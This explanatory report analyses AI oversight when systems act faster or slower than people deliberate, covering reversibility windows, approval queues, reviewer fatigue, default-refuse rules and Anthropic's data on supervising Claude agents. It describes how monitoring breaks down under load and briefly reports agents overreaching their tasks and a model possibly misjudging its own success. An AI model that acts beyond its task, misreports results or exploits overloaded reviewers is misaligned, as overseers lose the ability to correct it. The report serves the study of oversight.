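# Aligning AI systems that act much faster or much slower than people deliberate

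## What counts as too fast or too slow for human oversight?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Human oversight is people's ability to understand what a system does and to change or stop it in time. Both depend on how the system's timing compares with the time people need to think. Some systems act within milliseconds, and others give advice whose results appear decades later. AI research deals mostly with fast systems, so much of the evidence on slow decisions comes from other fields, including central banking, constitutional law and public works.

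On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million, according to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2013). Before the market opened, another of the firm's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails that pointed to an error in the program, and nobody acted on them. The program was ordinary software, but an AI system with the same access could do the same damage just as quickly.

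At the other extreme is a planning system for Copenhagen. Costa, Vandervoort and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Climate Adaptation*, used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, to choose and time flood works in the inner city from 2024 to 2100. The system only advises, and the researchers tested it in simulation. If a city followed such a plan, a project scheduled for 2040 would have sixty years of the plan ahead of it. Most of the officials who approved the project would retire before anyone could tell whether they had chosen well.

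### Four times to compare with deliberation

Whether an AI system is too fast or too slow for human oversight depends on deliberation time, the time people need to notice a matter, understand it, decide and act. Noticing is included because people can miss messages, as when emails went unread at Knight Capital.

Action cadence is how often a system makes decisions that take effect. When the gap between decisions is shorter than the time people need to deliberate, they face all the decisions made while they were thinking, rather than judging each one separately. Knight's router averaged about 1,500 orders a second, so if a supervisor had needed five minutes to read a warning, understand it and reach the off switch, the router would have sent about 440,000 more orders in that time.

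Effect lag is the time between a decision and its effect. A long lag gives people a chance to cancel a bad decision before it does anything. An order sent to an exchange allows a fraction of a second to cancel. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets deadlines of 2040 for choosing a design for the next generation of Thames flood defences and 2070 for having it in operation.

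Feedback lag is the time between a decision and the evidence that shows whether it was right. The Thames Barrier has been in service since 1982, and after four decades of use it is still unclear how long it will remain adequate. According to the IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*, its builders meant it to last until 2030, the Environment Agency said in 2023 that it should last until 2070, and officials have since told the *Financial Times* that it will need replacing between 2050 and 2060.

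The reversibility window is the period before an action becomes harder to undo. It may end long before the evidence arrives.

These quantities fit together in a simple way. If people can recognise a bad decision on its face, they can prevent the harm as long as their deliberation time is shorter than the effect lag. If they can recognise it only by its results, they have to wait for the results first, and a cheap repair is possible only when

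feedback lag + deliberation time < reversibility window.

With a trading router, deliberation alone takes longer than the time available to intervene. Feedback on a flood wall arrives only after that time has passed, so people lose nothing by deliberating for a year.

The same system can be fast on one of these measures and slow on another. The entries below are rough orders of magnitude.

| System | Action cadence | Effect lag | Feedback lag | Reversibility window |
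|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading router | Over a thousand orders a second | Fractions of a second | Seconds to minutes | Almost none once a trade executes |
| Coding agent | Several actions a minute | Immediate in the code, later for users | Minutes for a failed test, months for a poor design | Long for a draft, none for a payment |
| Central bank's rate decision | About eight a year | Minutes in markets, a year or more in prices | A year or more | The rate can change at the next meeting; effects under way cannot |
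| Flood barrier: choice of design | Once in several decades | About thirty years | Decades | Until building starts |
| Flood barrier: closing the gates | Only on dangerous tides | Hours | The same tide | Hours |

The coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software by itself, has the most uneven row. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that picks an outside software component and immediately writes code and tests around it. Nothing irreversible has happened, but by the time a developer looks, several pieces of work may depend on the choice. The agent's own later work has narrowed the reversibility window, because changing the component now means redoing whatever depends on it.

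By contrast, a central bank can reverse a rate change at its next meeting, about six weeks later, but by then it will rarely know whether the change was a mistake.

The decision to close a flood barrier can be very rare and still leave little time when it comes. Its rarity also gives staff few chances to learn from real closures. According to the Environment Agency's *The Thames Barrier*, forecasters get up to 36 hours' notice of dangerous conditions, and the gates close about four hours before the surge peaks. In the Netherlands, a computer decides whether to close the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, with operators as back-up. Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman report in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw* that the barrier first closed automatically in a storm on 21 December 2023, 26 years after it entered service. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control (2026)* describes a learned AI controller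 for 14 gates on the Danish west coast, which works out a new strategy whenever a new three-day forecast arrives. Its designers ruled out trial and error on the real gates because every mistake there would have real consequences.

### The two failures

People cannot intervene in time when a system acts too fast, or learn in time when it acts too slowly. A slow system's effects may also arrive after people's values have changed.

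Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), saw a common cause behind both. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that people might understand how a machine had worked only long after it had finished its task, when criticism no longer mattered. Being able to stop the machine would help little if they did not know when to do so. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no sense of where the body is, so the patient cannot stand. In his example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, the feedback arrives too late. The owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

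Wiener wrote that the trouble arises "irrespective of which system is the faster and which system is the slower". His example of a slow system was science, in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life. A scientist sees only a short stretch of it and can only partly check whether it still serves the ends he cares about. Wiener was thinking of a person inside a slow human process, not about planning software. Applying his point to AI advice on long-lived works is therefore an inference, though the person's position is much the same.

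Changing values make the slow case worse in a way that has no close parallel in a trading failure. People at Knight Capital wanted the same things at the end of the 45 minutes as at the start. The Copenhagen planner has to put prices on what residents care about. Costa and colleagues valued a cancelled trip at 80 per cent of its normal cost and converted delays into money using an official Danish figure for the value of time. Those choices are defensible for the 2020s, but a plan that runs to 2100 also applies them on behalf of later residents, who may rank dry streets, quick journeys and green squares quite differently.

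### Alignment, oversight and value fidelity

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the alignment problem as the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue goals that match what people, including the systems' developers, value or need, rather than goals nobody intended. It also notes that the leading companies have no clear method for training models that do this reliably. If such a method existed, it would matter less whether people could keep up with the systems.

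People oversee a system because they lack that guarantee. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026) describes oversight as a deliberate, often assigned task in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) requires more. An overseer must be prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who must approve every output but clicks "approve" without thinking does not meet that definition, even though the system cannot proceed without the click. High cadence produces this kind of approval because it leaves no time for judgement between clicks.

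Value fidelity is how closely a system's decisions match what the people it serves want, even as their wants change. A system that matches its users' goals at launch can lose fidelity over twenty years without changing, because its users change. Fast systems can also lose it through the combined effect of many small decisions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI secretary that handles a research leader's mail, dozens of items an hour. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, so someone checking any single refusal would see nothing wrong. The leader cares a great deal about supervising students, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice.

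### Watching live, reviewing later, setting limits beforehand

Baum and Laux classify oversight by when a person acts. In synchronous oversight, a person watches the system live and can step in immediately. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews logs or audits afterwards, so corrections affect only future decisions. In anticipatory oversight, people set limits and permissions before the system runs, and revise them after inspecting what it did. Oversight is synchronous rather than asynchronous if the person can act before a decision takes effect, even if a batch of decisions waits a week for approval.

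When a system acts at machine speed, nobody can oversee its individual decisions live. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver cannot correct it in the moment but may be able to adjust, within legal bounds, the distance at which it brakes. For AI agents, Baum and colleagues propose a fuller set of advance instructions: the purposes of the task, the actions that are off limits, the considerations that should guide unclear cases, and the conditions under which the agent must escalate a decision to a person, which restores live oversight at a few chosen points.

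People can also stop the whole system, but *Regulating AI Agents (2026)* points out that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when actions are irreversible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents (2026)* adds that restoring a system to an earlier state doesn't undo its effects on the outside world.

When an AI system acts quickly, people can still review its actions afterward, but only a sample of them. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which staff read about 50. Reviewers may also have to wait to learn whether their corrections had any effect. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who spent three months checking an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors remained unsure whether their corrections made any difference, and their feedback was incorporated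 into the model only once. The study was small and covered one course, but the same doubt seems likely wherever corrections go into a later update and reviewers can't see their effect.

Many office and coding agents work at speeds between these extremes, where all three kinds of oversight are available and the choice depends mostly on whether an action can be undone. *AI Agents Under EU Law (2026)* concludes that later review alone is not enough for actions such as emailing outsiders, moving money or altering live databases, because they cannot be reversed and the remaining risk is unacceptable. It proposes that the agent wait for a person's approval before taking such an action, and meanwhile continue with work that does not depend on it.

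For slow, rare decisions the order reverses. Live oversight is easy because a committee can spend a year on each decision before it takes effect, but the committee has to judge a forecast, since there are no results yet. Later review happens after the decision has been carried out, and with so few decisions there may be no next one to improve. Limits that people set in advance can still work if someone can revisit them while the system is in use. Baum and Laux include this condition in their definition of oversight, and they treat a choice that nobody can reopen as part of the design instead. They had AI systems in daily operation in mind. Over sixty years the condition is much harder to meet, because it requires an institution that still exists, still has the authority to change the limits, and whose members still know why the limits were set.

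### Speed and pace

A system's overall speed is a poor guide to whether people can follow it. Reichel and colleagues define speed as output per unit of time and pace as how that speed is distributed over time. Suppose two coding agents each make sixty changes in a working day. One runs without a break and presents everything in the evening, while the other stops after every ten changes. Their speed is identical, but the developer has six chances to redirect the second agent and only one chance, at the end, to respond to the first.

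An agent can also work at a pace people can't follow even if it spends most of its time idle. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that sessions of its Claude model spend around 80 per cent of the time waiting for human input. This waiting lowers the agent's average speed but doesn't slow its bursts of activity, and it gives companies a reason to remove the person. Reichel and colleagues suggest deliberately pausing agents so that developers can still influence important choices, but they have not yet tested this. A pause can also come too early, before the developer has enough information to make a decision.

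The distinction also applies to slow decisions. A city can add the same total height to a seawall over a century in ten large steps or in many small ones, and the small steps let it respond to each new measurement of sea level. Costa and colleagues object to an earlier AI planner for coastal defences because it could act only once every ten years. Even so, *Reinforcement learning–based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation (2025)* modelled seawalls for Manhattan and found that a strategy that kept taking in observations of sea-level rise cut the expected net cost by 6 to 36 per cent under moderate emissions, compared with conventional methods. The comparison did not isolate the effect of smaller steps, which add costs each time the builders return.

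## When does a human check come too late?

A reviewer who needs three minutes to judge an action may not get to it for half an hour if other requests came first. Deliberation time leaves out that delay, because it describes how long people take when they are free to attend to a matter. A human check works only if

detection + waiting + understanding + deciding + execution < reversibility window.

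Detection lasts until a warning or request reaches people, and waiting lasts until one of them is free to look at it. Execution covers the steps that put the answer into effect, such as cancelling a payment or restoring a file. If the system has already acted, time is counted from when it acted. If the system holds the action until a person answers, there is nothing to undo yet, and the limit becomes how long the task can wait before the delay itself causes harm.

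Nuclear regulators apply a similar test to plant staff who must work valves and switches by hand after a fire. Under the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), the time from the first cue to the moment harm occurs must exceed the time staff need to diagnose the problem and carry out the action. A crew that manages this once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable. For reliability, the Commission expects extra time to cover what a drill leaves out, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a slower crew. A company that times its AI reviewers during a quiet period also needs to allow extra time for conditions its test left out.

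If people cannot act in time, a machine may have to act instead. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, a US standard for nuclear plants uses response times to determine whether an operator may perform a safety action or the plant must automate it.

Tests of this kind usually cover one action at a time. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says a plant should set its alarm levels so that operators can complete a defined response before conditions get worse. An alarm that meets this standard on its own can fail it when many others sound at once. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, so even if they had split the work equally, each operator would have had less than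 five seconds per alarm.

Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors*, guidance on alarms at industrial sites, divides the response to an alarm into detection, diagnosis, planning and action. These stages leave out the time an alarm waits for someone to respond, which is the part that grows when alarms arrive faster than people can answer them.

### How long a request waits

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) applies queueing theory to this problem. SARC is a design in which the software around an AI agent enforces limits on the agent's actions, so the limits don't depend on the agent following its instructions. Some limits block an action outright, and others escalate it to a person. The escalated requests form a queue.

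The model needs three inputs:

- λ (lambda) is the average number of requests that arrive per hour.
- c is the number of reviewers.
- μ (mu) is the number of requests each reviewer can handle per hour.

The reviewers can handle cμ requests an hour between them, so they are busy for a share ρ = λ/(cμ) of their time. P(wait) is the probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy. It comes from the Erlang-C formula, which engineers first used for telephone exchanges, and for two reviewers it simplifies to 2ρ²/(1 + ρ). The average wait W, in hours, is then

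W = P(wait) / (cμ − λ).

The denominator is the reviewers' spare capacity. As it shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit. If requests arrive at least as fast as reviewers can handle them, the queue never settles at a stable average length.

Suppose two reviewers each handle 20 requests an hour, and a person can easily undo each action for the first ten minutes. The chance that a request waits longer than t hours is P(wait) × e^(−(cμ − λ)t), which gives the figures below.

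| | 30 requests an hour | 38 requests an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time reviewers are busy | 75% | 95% |
| Chance that a request has to wait | 64% | 93% |
| Average wait | 3.9 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Requests that wait over ten minutes | 12% | 66% |
| Requests whose wait and review together exceed ten minutes | 23% | 74% |

When requests rise from 30 to 38 an hour, an increase of about a quarter, the average wait rises sevenfold, and reviewers who usually answered in time usually no longer do. Nothing else about the reviewers has changed. They are busy 95 per cent of the time, which a manager who looked only at that figure might think was an efficient use of staff.

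Besanson's comparison of the average wait with the reversibility window is too lenient in two respects. In the quieter case, the average wait of 3.9 minutes is well within the ten-minute window, but one request in eight waits longer than ten minutes. The comparison also omits the review itself, which takes three minutes on average. When review time is included, nearly a quarter of the answers come too late. For actions where a mistake would be serious, a designer would need to limit the share of late answers as well as the average.

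The same arithmetic makes small increases in capacity worthwhile when reviewers are almost fully busy. At 38 requests an hour, a third reviewer would cut the average wait from 28 minutes to about one. Besanson suggests giving the agent a summary of the limits on its actions so that it proposes fewer that break them, and argues that halving the requests this way can do more for a saturated queue than hiring. In this example, halving them would cut the wait to just under a minute, which is slightly better than adding one reviewer and worse than adding two.

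Besanson also lists a tighter escalation rule as a remedy, because requests would then go out earlier. But a tighter rule also sends more requests, as Besanson points out. The longer queue could easily use up the time gained.

Real queues will often be worse than this one, because the formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other. An agent that works in bursts may send ten at once and then none for an hour. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that errors a reviewer misses can come back to the same team as complaints or repairs, so a reviewer who hurries to clear the queue may lengthen it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) uses a similar model of requests to human experts, in which the penalty for delay rises at least in proportion to the number of tasks in the system and may rise faster. When an agent escalates a request, it therefore adds to the delay for other requests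 in the queue.

### When no reviewer is free

A system needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. It can refuse the action by default or allow it by default.

Besanson requires the system to refuse an action if no human answers in time. In the paper's example, an agent that wants to place an order of €50,000 or more must wait for a purchasing manager to approve it. If the manager says no, the agent plans again. If 600 seconds pass without an answer, the system denies the order and ends the agent's run. Besanson argues that allowing unanswered orders would remove the safeguard whenever reviewers were overloaded, which is when it matters most.

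The queueing model gives a rough estimate of how many actions the rule would affect. If requests leave the queue for good after waiting ten minutes, about 3 per cent would go unreviewed at 30 requests an hour, and about 9 per cent at 38. Without the time limit, 66 per cent of requests at 38 an hour would wait more than ten minutes. The share is much lower with the limit because expired requests no longer delay the ones behind them. If the agents sent 60 requests an hour, 50 per cent more than the reviewers can handle, about a third would expire.

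Nine per cent of 38 requests an hour is three or four actions. If the default is to refuse, the sound actions among them are blocked only because the reviewers were busy, and some of these refusals cause a whole job to fail. If the agent tries again later, its request rejoins the queue and adds to the reviewers' load. If the default is to permit, the bad actions go ahead without review, and the organisation may learn of them only when it is too late to undo them.

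The better choice depends on whether acting or waiting does more damage. Refusal makes sense for a suspect purchase order, because a late order is usually a nuisance, while a fraudulent one may be impossible to recover. Automatic closure, as at the Maeslant barrier, makes sense for flood gates, because a city could flood if they stayed open while the duty engineer was on another call, whereas closing them unnecessarily mainly delays ships. A single system may need both rules for different actions.

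A strict rule that stops the work at every unanswered prompt also gives people a reason to turn the prompts off, which lets the agent do anything without approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and computer files, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking. They accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

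Organisations can avoid some of these choices by slowing the agents down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When requests exceed that load, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Automatic rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, so these need not enter the queue. The agents lose some speed, but the wait stays within limits that people chose in advance, as with automatic limits on stock exchanges.

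### Do reviewers get worse as they go?

In the queueing formula, a reviewer's hundredth answer counts as much as the first. Turan (2026) drops that assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity* and finds that, past a certain point, sending a person more actions to review makes the system less safe.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, with a deliberate emphasis on hard cases. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability r depended on ℓ, the number of reviews done so far:

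r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, that happens at the 65th review. In the example above, where two reviewers share 38 requests an hour, each would pass 25 reviews in about 80 minutes and reach the 65th in under three and a half hours.

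Dangerous actions can now get through either because a high threshold lets many run without review, or because a low one sends the reviewer so many actions that the later ones get little scrutiny. With a capacity of 25, the best setting escalated 64 per cent of the actions and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 per cent when everything was escalated. With a capacity of 50, the best setting escalated 72 per cent and let 22 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39 per cent when everything was escalated.

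These results depend entirely on the assumed curve. If the simulated reviewer never tired, escalating everything would let nothing through, so the experiment isn't evidence that people tire this way. Turan acknowledges this and leaves a study of human reviewers to future work. The labels are also one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, the three agreed only moderately.

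The idea of a reviewer whose performance changes with workload comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which also used simulated people. Its curve has a different shape, with accuracy improving as the person warms up, then peaking and declining. In the paper's example curves, accuracy settles towards levels between 50 and 70 per cent, far above Turan's 20 per cent. Both papers cite evidence that people tire, but that evidence doesn't establish how soon accuracy starts to decline or how far it falls, and the best escalation rate depends on both.

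The best test of the assumption comes from medicine. Since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss submarines after half an hour on duty, researchers have believed that people detect less the longer they search. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for this decline in the screening records of more than a million women in England, whose X-rays were read by 360 experts. The share of cancers the experts found stayed the same as they read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Data of that size would have shown a fall as steep as Turan's.

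The experts' behaviour did change. They spent an average of 74 seconds on the first case and 55 on the 200th. They also called back fewer women for further tests, with the rate falling from 4.7 per cent at the start of such a run to 3.2 per cent at the end. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts became more willing to call an image clear without becoming worse at telling healthy women from those with cancer. This did little harm because the women they stopped calling back were almost all healthy. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also review an earlier Norwegian study, in which false alarms fell by 19 per cent over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers found also fell, by about 5 per cent.

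For people who review an AI agent's actions, the equivalent change would be a growing readiness to approve them. This saves time and does little harm if nearly all the doubtful cases are harmless. But if dangerous actions look much like routine ones, even a small shift could let several more through.

The English result may not apply to a crowded approval queue. The experts set their own pace and chose when to rest, which someone with 38 requests an hour and a ten-minute deadline cannot do. They specialized in one kind of image, and two of them independently examined each case. An agent's reviewer may face a file deletion, then a payment, then an email, each with a plausible explanation. The study is strong evidence against a universal drop after a few dozen decisions, but it can't rule out a drop for people who work under time pressure.

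Turan's other assumption, that a fresh reviewer catches everything, is easier to reject. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group had to approve or block all 18. Another group reviewed only ten that an AI model had picked out, including all seven that went too far. The first group blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven and the second 53.9 per cent, so the shorter list did not help people catch more of them. Eighteen requests are too few to test Turan's capacity of 25, but people missed about two-fifths of the overreach before fatigue had much chance to set in. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmers often felt highly confident while missing faults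 in an agent's code.

Months of practice may affect how people review AI work more than hours of work do. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code came to approve more of it and comment less, though improvements in the code could explain part of the change.

An organisation can measure which curve describes its own staff. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slipping known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less often over time, and moving reviewers between tasks to limit fatigue. Planted errors are more informative, because a fall in disagreement could also mean the agent has improved. If reviewers catch fewer planted errors late in a shift, shorter shifts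 or fewer requests should help. If they miss many from the first hour, rest won't fix the problem, and they probably need clearer information about what each action would do.

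## How well do people supervise AI agents that outpace them?

The most detailed records of people working alongside fast agents come from Anthropic, which sells the Claude models and runs much of its own business with them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's staff usage logs, surveys, calendars and hiring records. By August 2026, agents that employees started and directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Among research staff the ratio was 19 to 1, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

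These ratios depend on how the researchers counted hours. They assumed a 40-hour week for each employee and added together the hours of all the agents a person ran, including helper agents started by other agents. Someone who keeps six agents running through the working day therefore has a ratio of six to one. The researchers counted the time a model spent producing text or using tools, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. This rule seems to imply that shorter waits count as agent hours, in which case the six agents would be active for less than six hours per human hour. The ratio is a better measure of how many agents each employee had to keep track of than of how much work the agents finished.

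### What were the agents waiting for?

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's figure of 80 per cent for the time Claude spends waiting for people is a share of elapsed session time or a share of delays. The text of *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, gives the first reading, but the summary attached to the article gives the second. An agent that lost only ten minutes in a day, eight of them to a slow human reply, would fit the second reading but not the first. PyTorchKR and *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) also describe a share of session time, so that is probably the right reading.

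A share of session time can vary widely depending on whether nights and breaks count as waiting. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of logs from two commercial coding agents, counts the whole gap between an agent's last activity and the person's next message as "human thinking", even if the person was asleep. The researchers then repeated the calculation with each gap capped at an hour.

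| Share of session time | Gaps counted in full | Gaps capped at one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a person | 91.6% | 64.3% |
| Model producing text | 3.2% | 13.6% |
| Tools running | 5.1% | 22.1% |

A few very long gaps make up most of the waiting. SyFI TraceLab found that half of all replies came within about 86 seconds, but one in ten took more than 15 minutes and one in a hundred took more than 11 hours. Anthropic's 30-minute rule applies to its count of agent hours, and it's unclear how the 80 per cent figure counts such gaps. We therefore can't safely conclude that an Anthropic employee who sits at a desk all day keeps each agent waiting for four-fifths of the day.

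An agent can wait a long time even when it is well supervised. Its session may still be open after it has finished and nobody needs anything more from it. An agent waiting for permission also does no harm, although its owner may resent the lost time. Supervising everything that agents produce while they are working is harder.

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their own agents produce in a week. At 250 words a minute, Hochstein (2026) reports in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, an employee would need 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of the material, and checking code usually takes longer than reading prose.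 Much of this output is intermediate work that nobody needs to see, so the estimate doesn't prove that engineers read too little. It does mean that they have to choose what to read, and that the quality of their supervision depends on that choice.

Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents. Hochstein mentions an agent that sorts other agents' requests, and agents that review each other's output. Building such tools, which the study calls "meta-work", accounted for 22 per cent of the average employee's interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent in autumn 2025. An automatic classifier produced these figures from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats, so they measure what people used Claude for, not how they spent their working hours.

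People put part of this effort into setting limits beforehand. Fortin, who writes for a company that sells software for approving agents' actions, reports that Anthropic's written standing instructions grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. Instructions spare people from answering the same question twice, but agents also act on whatever old documents they can find. Agents kept asking one employee for T-shirts and mugs long after that person's job had changed, because a months-old document about company merchandise still listed their name. This was only a nuisance, but an old document that named the wrong person to authorise payments could do real damage. Somebody has to find the outdated instructions among the thousands in force.

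The requests that do reach people are hard to prioritize. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger. Hochstein attributes this to the agents' poor sense of what the person is doing and what else needs attention. The problem makes a crowded queue worse, because reviewers who cannot tell which requests are urgent mostly have to take them in the order they arrive.

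Some evidence suggests that the work has not suffered. According to PyTorchKR, researchers compared code written by agents with code written by people, matching it by author, month and part of the codebase. People later deleted or reversed the two kinds at similar rates. This comparison is better than asking engineers whether they trust the agents, because it controls for the person and the project. But somebody has to notice a fault before deleting the code, and engineers can read only a small part of what their agents write. The measure also covers only the first 90 days, so it would miss a poor design that becomes a problem two years later. Anthropic published only aggregate figures, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

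### Does experience make people better supervisors?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is an earlier study that covers the company's customers as well as its staff. It used records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to measure how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which barely changed over several months. But the duration exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat.

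As people gained experience with Claude Code, they more often let it act without asking, and they also interrupted it more often. By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones.

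Anthropic interprets this as users moving, with experience, from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. A less comforting interpretation is that people grow tired of the prompts, turn them off and stop paying close attention. The rise in automatic approval fits both interpretations, but the rise in interruptions seems to support Anthropic's, since people who had stopped watching would have little reason to interrupt more often.

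That evidence is weaker than it looks, mainly because turning off the prompts changes how people refuse actions. Users who are asked to approve each action can refuse at the prompt without interrupting the agent, but with automatic approval on, they can refuse only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people objected to fewer of the agent's actions.

People also interrupt for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical information or a correction, while 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7 per cent came from users who already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they would have interrupted only about 3 per cent of turns to give information or a correction. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder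 tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have found the agent reliable from the start, so some of the difference between new and experienced users may arise because less satisfied users quit, rather than because people learned from experience.

Deciding between the two accounts requires knowing how many of the turns that experienced users did not interrupt (91 per cent) contained something they would have wanted to stop. If almost none did, supervision was working well. If many did, attention had faded and the interruptions caught only the obvious cases. Usage logs don't show what people overlooked, but the company could measure this by planting errors in automatically approved sessions as well as in approval queues.

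From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models would produce both changes even if supervision hadn't improved. Claude itself also judged which tasks had succeeded, so it could have mistaken some failures for successes.

Knowledge of the subject probably helps people supervise an agent more than familiarity with the tool does, since someone who has used Claude Code 750 times may still know little about the database it is changing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do and left Claude most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the field, the more work Claude did for each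 instruction. This is consistent with well-targeted supervision, because an expert can state a task precisely and leave the details to Claude.

However, the February study also found less supervision on the tasks that are hardest to follow. Among actions that customers' own agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, 87 per cent of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex tasks such as finding unknown security flaws. The true shares may be lower, because the automatic classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. Complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous, and only 0.8 per cent of all the actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 of the nearly one million sampled.

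The agent supplies some of the missing checks itself by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. A well-timed question directs a busy person's attention to a real choice, which a stream of permission requests fails to do. This check works only when the model can tell that it is unsure, so it misses confident mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always stop at the right moments.

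Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The case against requiring approval for every action is well supported. Some people switch off frequent prompts, and even those who answered every prompt in Yan's experiment missed many of the overreaching actions. The proposed alternative needs its own test, because someone who is able to intervene may still not notice that anything is wrong.

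### Does supervising agents wear away the skill it requires?

Supervisors may miss an error because they are distracted or because they no longer know the work well enough to recognise it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that prolonged use of agents causes both problems. It starts from a 1983 paper in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

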